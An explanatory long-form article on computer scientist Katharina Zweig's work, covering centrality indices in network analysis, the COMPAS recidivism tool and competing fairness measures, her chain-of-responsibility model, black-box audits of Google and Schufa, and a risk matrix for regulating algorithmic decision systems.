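# Katharina Zweig on algorithmic accountability and superintelligence

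## From network analysis to algorithmic accountability

Katharina Zweig (born 1976) is a German computer scientist who studies how computers make or prepare decisions about people. She holds a chair at RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau, a university in south-western Germany, and heads its Algorithm Accountability Lab. She also co-founded AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, and has written three bestselling books on artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. Zweig believes that people remain responsible for the effects of computed decisions, and she doubts that machines think or will soon surpass humans in nearly everything. Both positions come from her interest, since her student years, in when a computed result justifies a conclusion about the real world.

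Zweig first faced this question as a user of other people's methods. She began to study biochemistry in Tübingen in 1996 and added bioinformatics, then a new subject, two years later. Zweig (2019) recalls in *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl*, her first popular book, that neither course taught any statistics or philosophy of science. She was never sure whether she was entitled to use a given procedure, or whether its results meant much. She now considers this gap dangerous because scientists who never learn that they are only handling models easily come to believe that their methods draw objective truth out of data.

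In 2003 Zweig started a doctorate on complex networks in Michael Kaufmann's group at Tübingen, which she finished in 2007. Her university page then lists a fellowship at ELTE University in Budapest (2008–2009) and a junior research group in Heidelberg (2009–2012). In April 2012 she became a professor at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, now part of RPTU.

### Sixty measures of importance

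A network is a set of things (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). The nodes may be people, airports or proteins. Researchers often want to know which node is the most important, so they compute a number for each one, called a centrality index. Zweig counts about 60 such indices. In the preface to her textbook *Network Analysis Literacy*, Zweig (2016) describes how the number kept growing because someone would take a new data set, notice that no existing index matched their intuition about it, and propose another. As a doctoral student, she had to write about these indices for a handbook and felt lost among them.

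An article by the American network researcher Steve Borgatti helped her solve this problem. In *Centrality and Network Flow*, Borgatti (2005) argued that every centrality index contains a hidden assumption about what moves through the network and how. A parcel, for example, is in one place at a time and may take the shortest route. Gossip stays with the person who passes it on, and a flu virus has no tendency to take short routes. Borgatti sorted such flows by the paths they can take and the way they spread, and used simulations to show that an index gives the wrong answer when applied to a flow it was not designed for. He added that the most popular indices do not fit most of the flows that researchers care about.

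A network of six people is enough to show the problem. Anna, Ben, Clara and Emil all know one another. Dora knows Anna and Ben. Felix knows only Dora. The simplest index, degree, is the number of direct contacts a person has. Betweenness, another classic index, is calculated by finding the share of the shortest routes between each pair of other people that runs through that person, then adding up these shares.

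| Person | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 |
| Clara | 3 | 0 |
| Emil | 3 | 0 |
| Dora | 3 | 4 |
| Felix | 1 | 0 |

Anna and Ben tie for first place by degree. Dora clearly leads by betweenness, because everything that Anna, Ben, Clara or Emil send to Felix has to go through Dora. Clara and Emil can reach Dora and Felix through either Anna or Ben, so Anna and Ben split the credit for four pairs and get 2 points each. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Betweenness Centrality* explains that a go-between has power over those who depend on the connection, and that a second channel reduces this dependence.

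Both rankings are arithmetically correct. Borgatti and Everett (2006) note in *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* that one may want to know how often traffic passes through a node or how long it takes to get there. If the six people pass each letter from hand to hand along the shortest route, Dora handles the most letters. If they spread news by telling all their contacts at once, Anna or Ben is the better person to start with, since either reaches four people in the first round and Felix in the second. The data can be used to identify "the most important person" only once someone specifies what "important" means.

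Even for the letter, betweenness rests on further assumptions, which Zweig went through in a 2017 talk, also titled *Network Analysis Literacy*. The index treats all pairs as if they communicated equally often. If Anna, Ben, Clara and Emil never write to Felix, the network stays the same, but Dora's betweenness should now be 0 instead of 4, and Anna and Ben lead with 1 point each. Distant pairs also count for more, since a pair three steps apart adds two points to the total and a pair two steps apart adds only one.

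Even degree, which seems to assume nothing, can require the analyst to make a choice. In the same talk, Zweig presented work with her doctoral student Sude Tavassoli on the route networks of four airlines, in which Manchester had 1, 5, 5 and 12 connections. An analyst could use the lowest figure, 1, if an airport should be well connected with every airline, the highest, 12, if one good airline is enough, or the average, 5.75. Among the nine airports that appeared in all four networks, Manchester could rank as third most central or third least central, depending on this choice.

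Zweig concludes that two models have to fit before the result can be interpreted. The network must represent the real connections adequately, and the index must match the process that runs on them. She calls the ability to judge this "network analysis literacy", which means knowing when to apply which measure so that the result is meaningful for the system being studied. Borgatti, who wrote the foreword to her book, argues that network measures differ from hammers, which work much the same everywhere, because "if the model doesn't fit, the measure doesn't either."

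A measure with false assumptions might still rank the nodes usefully, and a practitioner may care about nothing else. To find out whether it does, someone has to compare the ranking with known outcomes, which researchers had seldom done. On its *Research* page, the Algorithm Accountability Lab complains that few methods in the field had been tested this way and calls for shared benchmark data with known correct answers.

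The mistakes also mattered outside universities, where people can be judged by numbers computed from their connections. The ethics chapter of Zweig's book discusses how critics used a co-authorship network to discredit a climate scientist. Her 2017 talk covered SKYNET, a US intelligence programme that searched for terrorist couriers and gave its top rating to a prominent Al Jazeera journalist.

### Decisions about people

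Four terms recur in Zweig's work from this point on. In *Algorithm Accountability*, a lecture for a general audience, Zweig (2016) describes an algorithm as a problem solver, the part that specifies how an input is connected with an output. Examples include a procedure for sorting names alphabetically and a route planner's method for finding the shortest way.

Machine learning means deriving decision rules from past data instead of writing them by hand. In her lecture *Dringend gesucht*, Zweig explains it with a small child, Sebastian, who is learning the difference between "hot" and "warm". Sebastian touches many things, is sometimes surprised by the result, remembers it, and gradually forms a general rule. A computer needs a structure for storing what it learns, such as a formula, a decision tree or a neural network, and ideally some feedback. To predict which offenders will commit another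 crime, for example, developers choose characteristics they expect to matter, such as age or earlier convictions. The computer tries different weights for these characteristics and keeps those that sort the past cases best, but people also decide what "best" means.

An algorithmic decision system is software that scores or classifies people or cases to prepare or make a decision about them. Zweig (2019) uses this division into scoring and classification in *Fragen und Lösungen zur ethischen Digitalisierung*, a talk on ethical questions of digitalisation. Examples include credit scoring and the automatic selection of job applicants. Zweig does not want to put all software under suspicion. In her slides on *Black-Box-Analyse-Methoden*, she narrows the field to systems that contain a learning component and decide about people.

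Such systems rely on assumptions similar to those behind centrality indices. A bank that uses a credit score assumes that the score measures something real and that this is what the bank ought to know before it decides. Unlike the network researcher, the bank can wait and see who repays, but only among the people it lent to. In her lecture, Zweig makes the same point about job applicants, saying that someone whom the software wrongly rejects may have no way to prove the prediction false.

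A socio-technical system is software together with the people and institutions that build it, use it and are affected by it. Zweig studies these together because users' behaviour and the software's effects depend on each other, so inspecting the program alone will miss part of what happens.

### A degree programme and a watchdog

Socioinformatics, the branch of computer science that deals with such systems, also draws on psychology, sociology and economics. Zweig designed a degree programme for it soon after she arrived in Kaiserslautern, and the first students started in the winter of 2013/14. RPTU describes the bachelor's and master's courses as the first of their kind in Germany. The accreditation agency ASIIN (2013) listed 50 places a year for each. It approved the master's course on 27 September 2013, with conditions or restrictions, according to EQAR's entry *Sozioinformatik* (2013)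 in the European register of such decisions.

The university illustrates the subject's purpose with a 2012 project in which researchers planned to judge people's creditworthiness by their contacts on social networks. Public resistance quickly ended the project. A computer scientist who looked only at the accuracy of the predictions would not have foreseen this, so students also learn empirical social research, game theory, ethics and law. To make room, the university originally dropped advanced mathematics and theoretical computer science from the curriculum, but it considerably strengthened the formal foundations again in 2019, partly in response to students. Zweig received a national teaching prize, the Ars legendi Faculty Prize, for the programme in 2017.

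AlgorithmWatch grew out of a different concern, namely who supervises these systems once they are in use. In her talks, Zweig proposed a kind of TÜV for algorithms, modelled on the German associations that inspect cars and machinery. The slides of Zweig (2022) describe an independent, non-profit body that would award seals of approval, check as few algorithms as possible because most are harmless, and avoid becoming another obstacle to innovation. The founding of AlgorithmWatch comes next in the slides, although the organisation became a research and advocacy group rather than an inspectorate.

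AlgorithmWatch went public on 4 May 2016 (AlgorithmWatch, 2016). Zweig presented it at re:publica, a conference on digital society in Berlin, in a talk titled *Democracy in the Age of Algorithms* (2016). Her co-founders were the legal philosopher Lorena Jaume-Palasí and the journalists Lorenz Matzat and Matthias Spielkamp. The four set out their principles on algorithmic decision making (ADM) in *The ADM Manifesto*. They wrote that ADM is never neutral and that its creators, who include more people than the software's designers, are responsible for its results. They also demanded that democratic societies make ADM systems intelligible through a mix of technology, regulation and oversight bodies.

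Their definition of the process supports the point about responsibility, because it states that humans define both the model for interpreting the results and the model for acting on them. The process runs from the design of data collection, through the analysis, to an automatic action. According to its *Mission Statement*, AlgorithmWatch meant to analyse the effects of these processes, explain them to the public, connect experts and help develop ideas for oversight. The founders received the Theodor Heuss Medal for this work in 2018. Zweig is no longer listed as an owner on AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders* page, which names Christina Elmer, Angela Müller and Spielkamp.

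### The lab and its people

In 2017 Zweig renamed her research group from the Graph Theory and Complex Network Analysis Group to the Algorithm Accountability Lab. She said that she had extended the question from her network book to data science in general, and that the old name no longer fitted.

Two of her doctoral students worked out what accountability could mean in practice. Tobias Krafft and Zweig examined the predictions of COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. His dissertation, *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Krafft, 2024), gives a step-by-step procedure for testing a system without knowledge of its inner workings. He wrote it for people who are not computer scientists, such as consumer advocates and regulators, and also discusses which questions such tests cannot settle.

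Before his doctorate, Marc Hauer spent 15 months as a software developer tracing faults in code. When he read about failures of AI systems, he often thought that someone should have noticed the fault during development. In his dissertation, *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2024), Hauer divides development and use into eight phases, from the first requirements to evaluation in practice, and asks what an inspector could examine in each. He also covers audits and tests for unfair treatment. He adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Software cannot be such an actor in any ordinary sense, which is one reason Zweig keeps looking for the people behind it.

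In Trademas, a current project at the lab, Zweig and the social psychologist Anja Achtziger are studying whether explainable AI methods, which are meant to make a system's output understandable to people, do what their users believe they do. The project's *Team* page also lists Lukas Brand, a theologian by training, who examines the thesis that thinking and understanding emerge in language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

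### Books and public role

Zweig's three popular books, all in German, follow the same path:

- *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* ("An algorithm has no sense of tact", 2019) explains how computers come to judge people and where readers can intervene. MIT Press published the English translation, *Awkward Intelligence*.
- *Die KI war's!* ("The AI did it!", 2023) is about responsibility for automated decisions that go wrong.
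- *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* ("Does the AI know that it knows nothing?", 2025) turns to language models and what they can be said to understand.

In Germany, Zweig is at least as well known for explaining computer science as for her research. She received the Communicator Award in 2019 for her public work on the ethical and political consequences of algorithms, and the Order of Merit of the Federal Republic in October 2025, according to London Speaker Bureau, which represents her. She sat on the German parliament's commission on AI from 2018 to 2020, has spoken at re:publica, and gives broadcast and podcast interviews.

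## How errors enter a decision system and who answers for them

Zweig uses a model called the long chain of responsibilities to find the people behind a faulty computed decision. The chain is the series of human choices, from collecting data to using the result, at which a decision system can go wrong. *Wo Maschinen irren können* ("Where machines can err"), her 2018 study with Sarah Fischer and Konrad Lischka for the Bertelsmann Foundation, is about this model, and her 2019 book uses it throughout. In the book, she describes building such systems as tinkering, with some parts held together by string. She argues that only two links in the chain need technical knowledge, and that lay people can and should have a say at every link.

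Her main example is COMPAS, the software for predicting reoffending that she examined with Krafft. The company Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it in 1998, and courts in several US states consult it, often before sentencing. COMPAS sorts people into ten risk classes, grouped as low (1–4), medium (5–7) and high (8–10). It predicts crime in general and violent crime separately. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published the scores of about 7,000 people arrested in Florida in 2013 and 2014, together with what they did afterwards, which let outsiders compare predictions with outcomes.

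### From the records to the score

Police and courts shape the data before developers see them. In a handout for the German parliament's AI commission, the Algorithm Accountability Lab notes that a system trained on convicted offenders misses everyone who was never caught and includes innocent people who are in prison. The developers then choose which facts to use. For COMPAS, these include age, sex and earlier offences, but also whether a person's parents or siblings broke the law and whether the parents divorced early. Zweig objects that people aren't responsible for such circumstances and can't change them. Car insurers also judge new drivers by what similar people did, but after that the drivers' own record determines what they pay.

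Developers of decision software used in court leave out ethnicity, but a system can still learn discrimination from its training data, as Zweig warns in the talk *Sind Computer die besseren Richter?* ("Are computers the better judges?"). Other facts can stand in for ethnicity. If police stop one group more often, for example, its members will have more arrests on record.

The next link is measurement, where someone has to turn a vague idea into a number. Zweig calls this operationalisation. Her example is software that assigns children to schools so that their journeys are short. The software could minimise the average journey or ensure that no child travels longer than a set maximum. These goals can produce different assignments, and computer scientists have no special authority to choose between them. To measure reoffending, developers might count any new offence recorded within two years,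 but then someone whose only new crime goes unreported would be counted as not having reoffended.

Data scientists also choose the learning method. A slide from the Algorithm Accountability Lab (2018) adds the people who developed and programmed that method, so a fault may predate the project in which it is discovered. Even a faultless method leaves room for choice. The lab's handout uses two invented hormones, "Sanftosan" and "Kriminolin", that help to predict who becomes a criminal. Readers have to draw a straight line on a chart of blood values to separate the criminals from the innocent. Every possible line misclassifies at least four people, and at least three different lines misclassify exactly four. Without anyone having miscalculated, a newcomer could therefore count as dangerous or harmless depending on which line is chosen.

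To choose between the lines, someone has to decide which mistakes are worse. The handout contrasts the English jurist William Blackstone, who would rather let ten criminals go than imprison one innocent person, with the former US vice president Dick Cheney, who leaned the other way. Their preferences lead to drastically different lines. Zweig and Krafft (2018) write in *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen* that, in practice, the design team makes this choice when it picks one of several dozen quality measures.

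### What "70 percent correct" means

The vendor advertised COMPAS as about 70% correct. Krafft and Zweig confirmed this figure with ProPublica's data in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* (2018), but argue that it measures the wrong thing for a courtroom.

The figure is the "area under the curve", or AUC. To calculate it, one forms every possible pair of one person who reoffended and one who did not. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the reoffender has the higher score, so random scores would reach about 50%. A judge who sees a defendant in the high-risk class needs to know something else, namely how many people in that class really reoffend. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), or hit rate:

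PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

TP (true positives) is the number of flagged people who reoffend, and FP (false positives) is the number of flagged people who do not.

Krafft and Zweig show how much the AUC and the hit rate can differ. In their example, they rank 100 people by risk, and the ten who reoffend are at positions 4, 5, 19, 20, 21, 35, 36, 59, 60 and 66. Pairing each of these ten with each of the other 90 gives 900 pairs. The ranking places the reoffender higher in 630 of them, so the AUC is 70%. But if a court treats the top ten as high-risk, only two of them reoffend, and the hit rate is 20%. Most of the correctly ranked pairs involve people far down the list, whom nobody would have flagged. In his master's thesis, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikationen im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2018), Krafft found that the two measures can differ by as much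 as 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The AUC suits some decisions. If two people apply for a job that has to be filled at once, the employer only needs to know which of them is better. Judges, however, have to decide whether each defendant's risk is high enough to matter, rather than choose between two defendants.

Zweig reports in her 2019 book that a little over 70% of the people COMPAS placed in the highest risk category for general reoffending did reoffend, but only about 25% of those it flagged for violent crime committed one. The 2018 chapter gives lower figures for the high-risk class, around 50% and 20%. The difference may come from where the cutoff for high risk was set, since a larger high-risk group usually has a smaller share of people who reoffend. By either set of figures, at least three in four people flagged for violence were not known to have committed a new violent crime.

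### Would guessing do as well?

Zweig adds that guessing that took general reoffending rates into account would have been only slightly worse. Whether this is true depends on the measure. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people will commit a violent crime, and a court flags 100 people.

| Method | Reoffenders among those flagged | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| System with a 25% hit rate | 25 | 850 |
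| Flagging 100 people at random | 10 | 820 |
| Flagging nobody | none flagged | 900 |

The system's hit rate is 2.5 times that of chance, but it makes barely more correct decisions overall than chance would, and fewer than flagging nobody would.

In ProPublica's data, roughly 11% of defendants had a new violent offence on record within two years, and about 45% had a new offence of any kind. Zweig's figure of 25% for violent crime is therefore more than twice the hit rate of guessing, and her 70% for general crime is about one and a half times the hit rate of guessing. Only the 2018 chapter's figure of 50% for general crime comes close to what she says.

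Zweig's talk on computers as judges also counts against the remark. In it, she discusses a tool from Oregon that ranks 72 of 100 pairs correctly. She illustrates this level of quality with a ranking in which 42% of the high-risk class reoffend, 31% of the middle class and 5% of the low-risk class. Such a ranking could help an authority give a few therapy places to the people at highest risk, but it is a much weaker basis for keeping someone in prison.

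The book also cites research in which lay people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. According to the Science Media Center's *Genauigkeit von Algorithmen bei Vorhersage für Risiko von Rückfallkriminalität*, Goel and colleagues (2020) could repeat this result only when participants judged from five facts. Participants did worse than the software when they had more information and never learned whether they were right, which is closer to real conditions. But the study also partly supports Zweig, because COMPAS and a similar tool were only as accurate as always predicting "no" where reoffending was rare. The participants were not judges, so neither study shows whether COMPAS improves on what courts would do without it.

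### Two meanings of "fair"

ProPublica's main accusation was racial bias. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people had a medium or high score. By this standard, a system is fair if people who do not reoffend run the same risk of a false alarm in each group.

The vendor replied that this was not the usual measure, and that a score should instead mean the same for everyone. If 60% of all people in class 8 reoffend, the rate should be 60% among both the Black people and the white people in that class. Zweig and Krafft accept that COMPAS is fair in this sense.

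Both sides could be right because the groups reoffend at different rates. Zweig and Krafft illustrate the problem with two invented groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 105 | 135 |
| Reoffenders | 45 (43%) | 45 (33%) |
| People flagged as high-risk | 36 | 24 |
| Reoffenders among those flagged | 30 (83%) | 20 (83%) |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 90 (4.4%) |

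A flag means the same in both groups, as the vendor demands. Yet a harmless member of group A is more than twice as likely to receive one. The reason follows from the definitions:

false positive rate = (reoffenders / non-reoffenders) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × share of reoffenders flagged

The first factor is 0.75 in group A and 0.5 in group B. If the hit rate and the share of reoffenders flagged are the same for both groups, group A's false positive rate must be 1.5 times group B's. A designer could make the false positive rates equal, but would then have to miss more of group A's reoffenders or let the hit rate differ between the groups. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that such fairness criteria cannot all hold when base rates differ, unless the predictions are perfect.

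Someone therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and Zweig and Krafft do not want to leave this to a small team of computer scientists. They also take conflicting criteria as a sign that a situation may be unsuitable for an algorithmic decision system. This is less convincing because, as they observe, human judges face the same conflict. Replacing the software with a judge only makes the choice harder to see. Their other proposal, to use several systems built by different teams, would at least make the disagreement visible.

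### From the score to the sentence and back

A score still has to be interpreted. If 40% of the people in a class reoffended, that figure only describes what happened to them, and a new member of the class merely looks similar on paper. In her talk on computers as judges, Zweig jokes that a cat with seven lives and a 40% risk would reoffend in about three of them, but a person has only one life. She calls assigning the group's rate to an individual "algorithmic kin liability" (*algorithmische Sippenhaftung*), after the practice of punishing people for what their relatives did. The criticism applies to any statistical forecast, including an experienced judge's hunch about "this type of offender". Zweig and Krafft still distinguish the two, because human prejudice can at best serve as a flexible first clue, whereas a finished system applies its rules without exception.

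Next, someone acts on the score. In principle a judge can ignore it. But if a judge releases a person against the software's advice and that person commits a crime, the judge looks worse than one who followed a wrong recommendation. Zweig describes this as delegating responsibility. The pressure to follow the software grows when using it counts as best practice and when decision-makers have little time. Courts and authorities can influence this step by training both the staff who enter the data and the people who make the final decision.

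The last link is feedback. Social media companies constantly learn whether their predictions were right, because users click on a post or ignore it. Courts learn only about the people they release, just as banks learn only about the people they lend to. A prisoner whom a court keeps locked up because of a high score cannot prove the score wrong. The system can therefore learn from people it wrongly classified as harmless, but hardly from those it wrongly classified as dangerous. Zweig and Krafft wrote in 2018 that the effect of such one-sided feedback on learning systems was still unclear.

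### Three cases outside the courts

In *Die KI war's!*, Zweig (2023) applies the same approach to a series of incidents. She compares them to detective stories, except that there is usually no single culprit and several people have made mistakes.

In the first of these incidents, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson and his wife Jamie both applied for the Apple credit card in November 2019. By Zweig's account, he received a limit of about 1,000 dollars and she received about 50, although her credit score turned out to be higher than his. His angry posts spread widely, and her limit was quickly raised. Zweig does not conclude that the software was sexist. She argues that identical inputs produce identical outputs, so some input must have differed, and that the real scandal was that the couple could not find out which. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination.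 The system clearly failed at the end of the chain, where customers need an explanation and a way to correct false data.

Another chapter is about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed. Face recognition software had matched his old driving licence photo to a blurry picture from a shop's security camera. Such a match is only a lead, but the police treated it as grounds for an arrest, so the worst failures were in interpreting the match and acting on it.

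In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The failures ranged from the developers' assumptions to the supervision of the car on the road. US accident investigators found that the system had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her. Its developers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

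### Decisions that cannot be checked

The decision in each of the three cases depended on a factual question, such as whether Williams was the man in the picture or whether there was a person on the road. Zweig distinguishes such decisions from those that cannot be checked against facts. Her example is grading, where no later event will show that a grade was "true". A student who fails the final repeat of an exam may not study computer science at any other German university, so Zweig has to be able to justify the grade to the student and to her colleagues.

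If a system's decisions can be checked, people can test it on known cases and count its mistakes without understanding how it works. Otherwise, the only way to judge a decision is to examine how the system reached it. Most current AI methods do not fully allow this, and Zweig holds that there are fundamental reasons why people cannot understand some machine decisions. When neither the users nor the people affected can get a satisfactory explanation, she wants them to question whether the system should be used, instead of arguing about single results. She is also unconvinced that success in translation or product recommendations shows that computers can judge people.

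Predictions about people fall between the two types. ProPublica's data let people check the COMPAS risk classes as a whole, but nobody can check whether a particular defendant really had a 25% risk. Good statistics can therefore justify using a tool without justifying a decision about an individual.

People may not do any better. An examiner can always give reasons for a grade, but these may not be what led to it. Zweig cites a study in which judges took fewer risks in parole decisions the longer they had gone without a break. Still, a student can question an examiner's reasons and appeal against them, and Zweig wants to protect that part of the process.

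### Many shoulders

One objection to the chain is that if so many people contribute to a decision, perhaps nobody is responsible for it. The Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities (BBAW, 2020) warns that responsibility becomes diffuse among those who select the data, program the algorithm and supervise the system. Initiative D21, a German network for the digital society, says it is extremely difficult to identify who is responsible for a wrong decision, and notes that sanctions require a clear answer. Zweig concedes in her 2019 book that the length of the chain is a problem for this reason.

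People choose the data, the goal and the measure of success, so Zweig does not regard the software as an actor or blame it for errors. According to her lab's handout for parliament, keeping track of all these choices is difficult but not impossible.

In *Die KI war's!* Zweig also gives the more practical answer that whoever uses a system is the first to answer to the customers, no matter who built it. This gives an affected person someone to turn to without first having to investigate the whole chain. Some of Heinemeier Hansson's critics told him to blame Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, instead of Apple. Zweig replies that this has no bearing on whether the algorithm works as it should.

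US civil rights law can require an institution to fix a rule that puts a group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to. Zweig gives the example of a school that sends every late pupil to the head teacher. Asian-American children are late more often because their bus is late, so the school has to change the rule or the bus timetable. She explains that German law traditionally looks for a perpetrator and examines that person's intentions. She would first establish the harm and stop it, and ask about intentions afterwards.

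This works better for repairing harm than for assigning guilt. After Herzberg's death, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In court, the blame fell on the last person in the chain, although investigators had found failures much further up. A court that uses COMPAS could end up in a similar position, because it has to answer for the sentence but can explain a score only as far as the company that owns the software allows.

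## Checking systems from outside and regulating them by risk

Outsiders often cannot see how a decision system works because its owner keeps the code secret. A black-box audit tests the system without the code, by comparing its inputs and outputs. Software engineers already used this method when Nicholas Diakopoulos, an American journalism scholar, proposed in 2014 to apply it to systems that affect the public. Krafft and Zweig (2019) distinguish such checks from mere transparency in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a report for Germany's consumer federation. An operator creates transparency by supplying information about a system, but someone else has to be able to test whether the information is true.

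### Donated search results

Zweig's lab and AlgorithmWatch tested the method on Google before the German federal election of 24 September 2017. The internet activist Eli Pariser had warned in 2011 that personalised search results could enclose people in "filter bubbles", where they see only news that fits their views. In *What did you see?*, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) name four conditions for a dangerous bubble. An algorithm must tailor results to individuals, these results must hardly overlap, their content must be politically charged, and people must rarely use other sources. If there is little personalisation, the bubble cannot form.

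For the project, called Datenspende ("data donation"), volunteers installed a browser plug-in. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google and Google News for the names of the same seven parties and nine leading politicians, and sent the first page of results to a server. Since all the plug-ins searched for the same words at the same times, differences in wording or in the day's news could not explain differences in the results.

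People installed the plug-in 4,384 times, but much of the data was unusable. The first Firefox version gave all its users the same ID, so the researchers threw out its records, which made up 34% of the donated links from the ordinary Google search. They also removed result lists that were faulty or mostly in foreign languages. This left 1,705 users and 302,813 result lists for the ordinary search over the five weeks before the election.

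To measure overlap, the researchers took every pair of donors who had searched for the same name at the same time and counted the links that both had received. They then calculated how much room this left for personalisation:

room for personalisation = average length of a list − average number of shared links

| Search term | Average length | Shared links | Room for personalisation | Same, without clearly regional sites |
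|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Merkel | 9.0 | 7.9 | 1.1 | not calculated |
| AfD | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Greens | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| CDU | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| CSU | 9.0 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

For all nine politicians, only one or two links differed on average. The parties' results varied more, largely because Google showed people the website of their local party branch. The exception was the CSU, whose lists seem to have differed mainly in their news articles. These figures are all upper limits, because two people can receive different links for reasons unrelated to their interests.

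A few lists were quite different from the rest. Some users who searched for "CSU", the Bavarian party, got results for Colorado State University. The researchers could produce similar lists by changing the search language in a Google account, so they attributed these cases to language settings.

Krafft and colleagues conclude that Google was not creating isolated filter bubbles in these searches. However, their donors were volunteers who did not represent all Google users, and many had presumably read about the project on its media partner, Spiegel Online. The researchers reply that English-language users in different countries also received very similar lists, so similarity among the donors probably doesn't fully explain the result. The question remains open because nobody knows how much these users differed in their politics.

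The choice of search terms is another limit. A search for a party's name is likely to return its own website and its Wikipedia entry, whereas a search about immigration might leave more room for personalisation. Comparing users' results also cannot reveal a bias that affects all users equally. The plug-in also affected what it measured, because its automatic searches visibly raised the search volume for less popular names, such as the Left Party politician Dietmar Bartsch.

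The study is more convincing as a demonstration that outsiders can monitor a search engine cheaply and without its operator's help. The researchers could not do the same with Facebook, which offered no interface for collecting political posts without also collecting private messages.

### Donated credit reports

OpenSCHUFA used donations to investigate how Schufa, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates its scores. AlgorithmWatch and the German branch of the Open Knowledge Foundation started the project together in early 2018. Zweig is connected to it as a co-founder of AlgorithmWatch, but it was not a project of her lab. AlgorithmWatch's project page (2019) credits another co-founder, Lorenz Matzat, with the idea and with leading the project.

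Everyone in Germany can ask Schufa for a copy of their record. On its *OpenSCHUFA* page, AlgorithmWatch asked donors for the main table of this record and some demographic details, but not for names, addresses or dates of birth. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018), the campaign led to 100,000 requests for personal data, more than 30,000 of them to Schufa, and more than 3,000 donations. Data journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk and Spiegel Online analysed about 2,800 of the donations.

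They did not find the formula. According to bank und markt's *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), Schufa pointed out that the sample covered only 0.0042% of the 67.5 million people in its files. That percentage is less damaging than it sounds, because a random sample of 2,800 people is enough to estimate a share of the population to within about two percentage points. But the donors were not a random sample, and reconstructing a formula with many factors takes far more data than such an estimate. The journalists could still report on individual cases. The press list in AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* (2018) includes a broadcast about people who became a credit risk through no fault of their own.

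Schufa also objected to the project's aim, arguing in a statement in bank und markt (2018) that publishing the formula would encourage abuse and fraud. Krafft and Zweig take this problem seriously. People who want a loan will try to improve their score, and they benefit most from learning the rules when only a few systems dominate the market. Krafft and Zweig therefore want access to information about a system to be decided case by case. For instance, an inspector could examine a formula that remains secret from the public.

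Court rulings have since helped people with poor credit scores more than donated data has. In December 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In February 2025, it ruled that people can demand an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a decision.

### The risk matrix

Checking every decision system this thoroughly would be expensive and mostly pointless. Krafft and Zweig therefore proposed a risk matrix, a grid that determines how strictly to regulate a system based on the harm it could do and how dependent people are on its decision.

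Harm includes everything that wrong decisions do to individuals, plus any damage to society beyond the sum of these effects. For example, a single false news story in someone's feed does them little harm, but millions of such stories can undermine trust in a democracy.

In the 2019 version, dependence meant how hard it is to get a second assessment from a competing system or a person. *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, by Krafft, Zweig and König, later broadened this to the "scope for agency loss", a term from economic theory about delegating tasks. It describes how far a system can depart from what the people affected may legitimately expect of it. The scope is larger if those people cannot switch to another system, if they cannot judge the results for themselves, if the system may learn unforeseen rules, or if it decides without any human review.

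The grid has five classes. Each one keeps the duties of the classes below it and adds its own:

| Class | Additional duties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, but inspectors investigate if they suspect harm | Clothing recommendations |
| 1 | Operators name the learning method and quality measure, describe the system's role in the decision, and provide an interface for black-box audits | Google's search engine, as long as it personalises little |
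| 2 | Operators disclose what data they use and where it comes from, and let inspectors recalculate the system's quality | Job advertisements, selection of applicants |
| 3 | Inspectors get the training data and can repeat the learning process or examine the code; operators use only explainable methods | Targeted election advertising, cancer diagnosis from scans |
| 4 | No learning system at all, unless a sufficiently large overall benefit can be proved | China's planned citizen score, as the 2019 report describes it |

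Class 3 requires more than publishing the code. When France released its tax software in 2017, the program had over 17,000 variables and was written in its own language, "m". The authorities did not supply the tool needed to run it, so outsiders could not test the program until hackathon participants built one.

### Placing two systems in the grid

A shop's product recommendations, for example, belong in class 0 of the grid. A bad suggestion does hardly any harm, since customers notice at once that they dislike a suggested shirt and can go to another shop. If there were signs that the system was showing one group of customers more expensive goods, inspectors would compare the average prices shown to each group. If they found a real difference, the system could move up to class 1, and its operator would have to provide a permanent interface for audits.

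The class also depends on how a system is used and who is affected. If the same kind of system advertised untested treatments to vulnerable patients, Krafft and Zweig would consider not using a learning system at all. They also discuss YouTube's automatic playback, where the same software and data pose a greater risk to a toddler whose parents have left the room than to an adult, who can stop a disturbing video.

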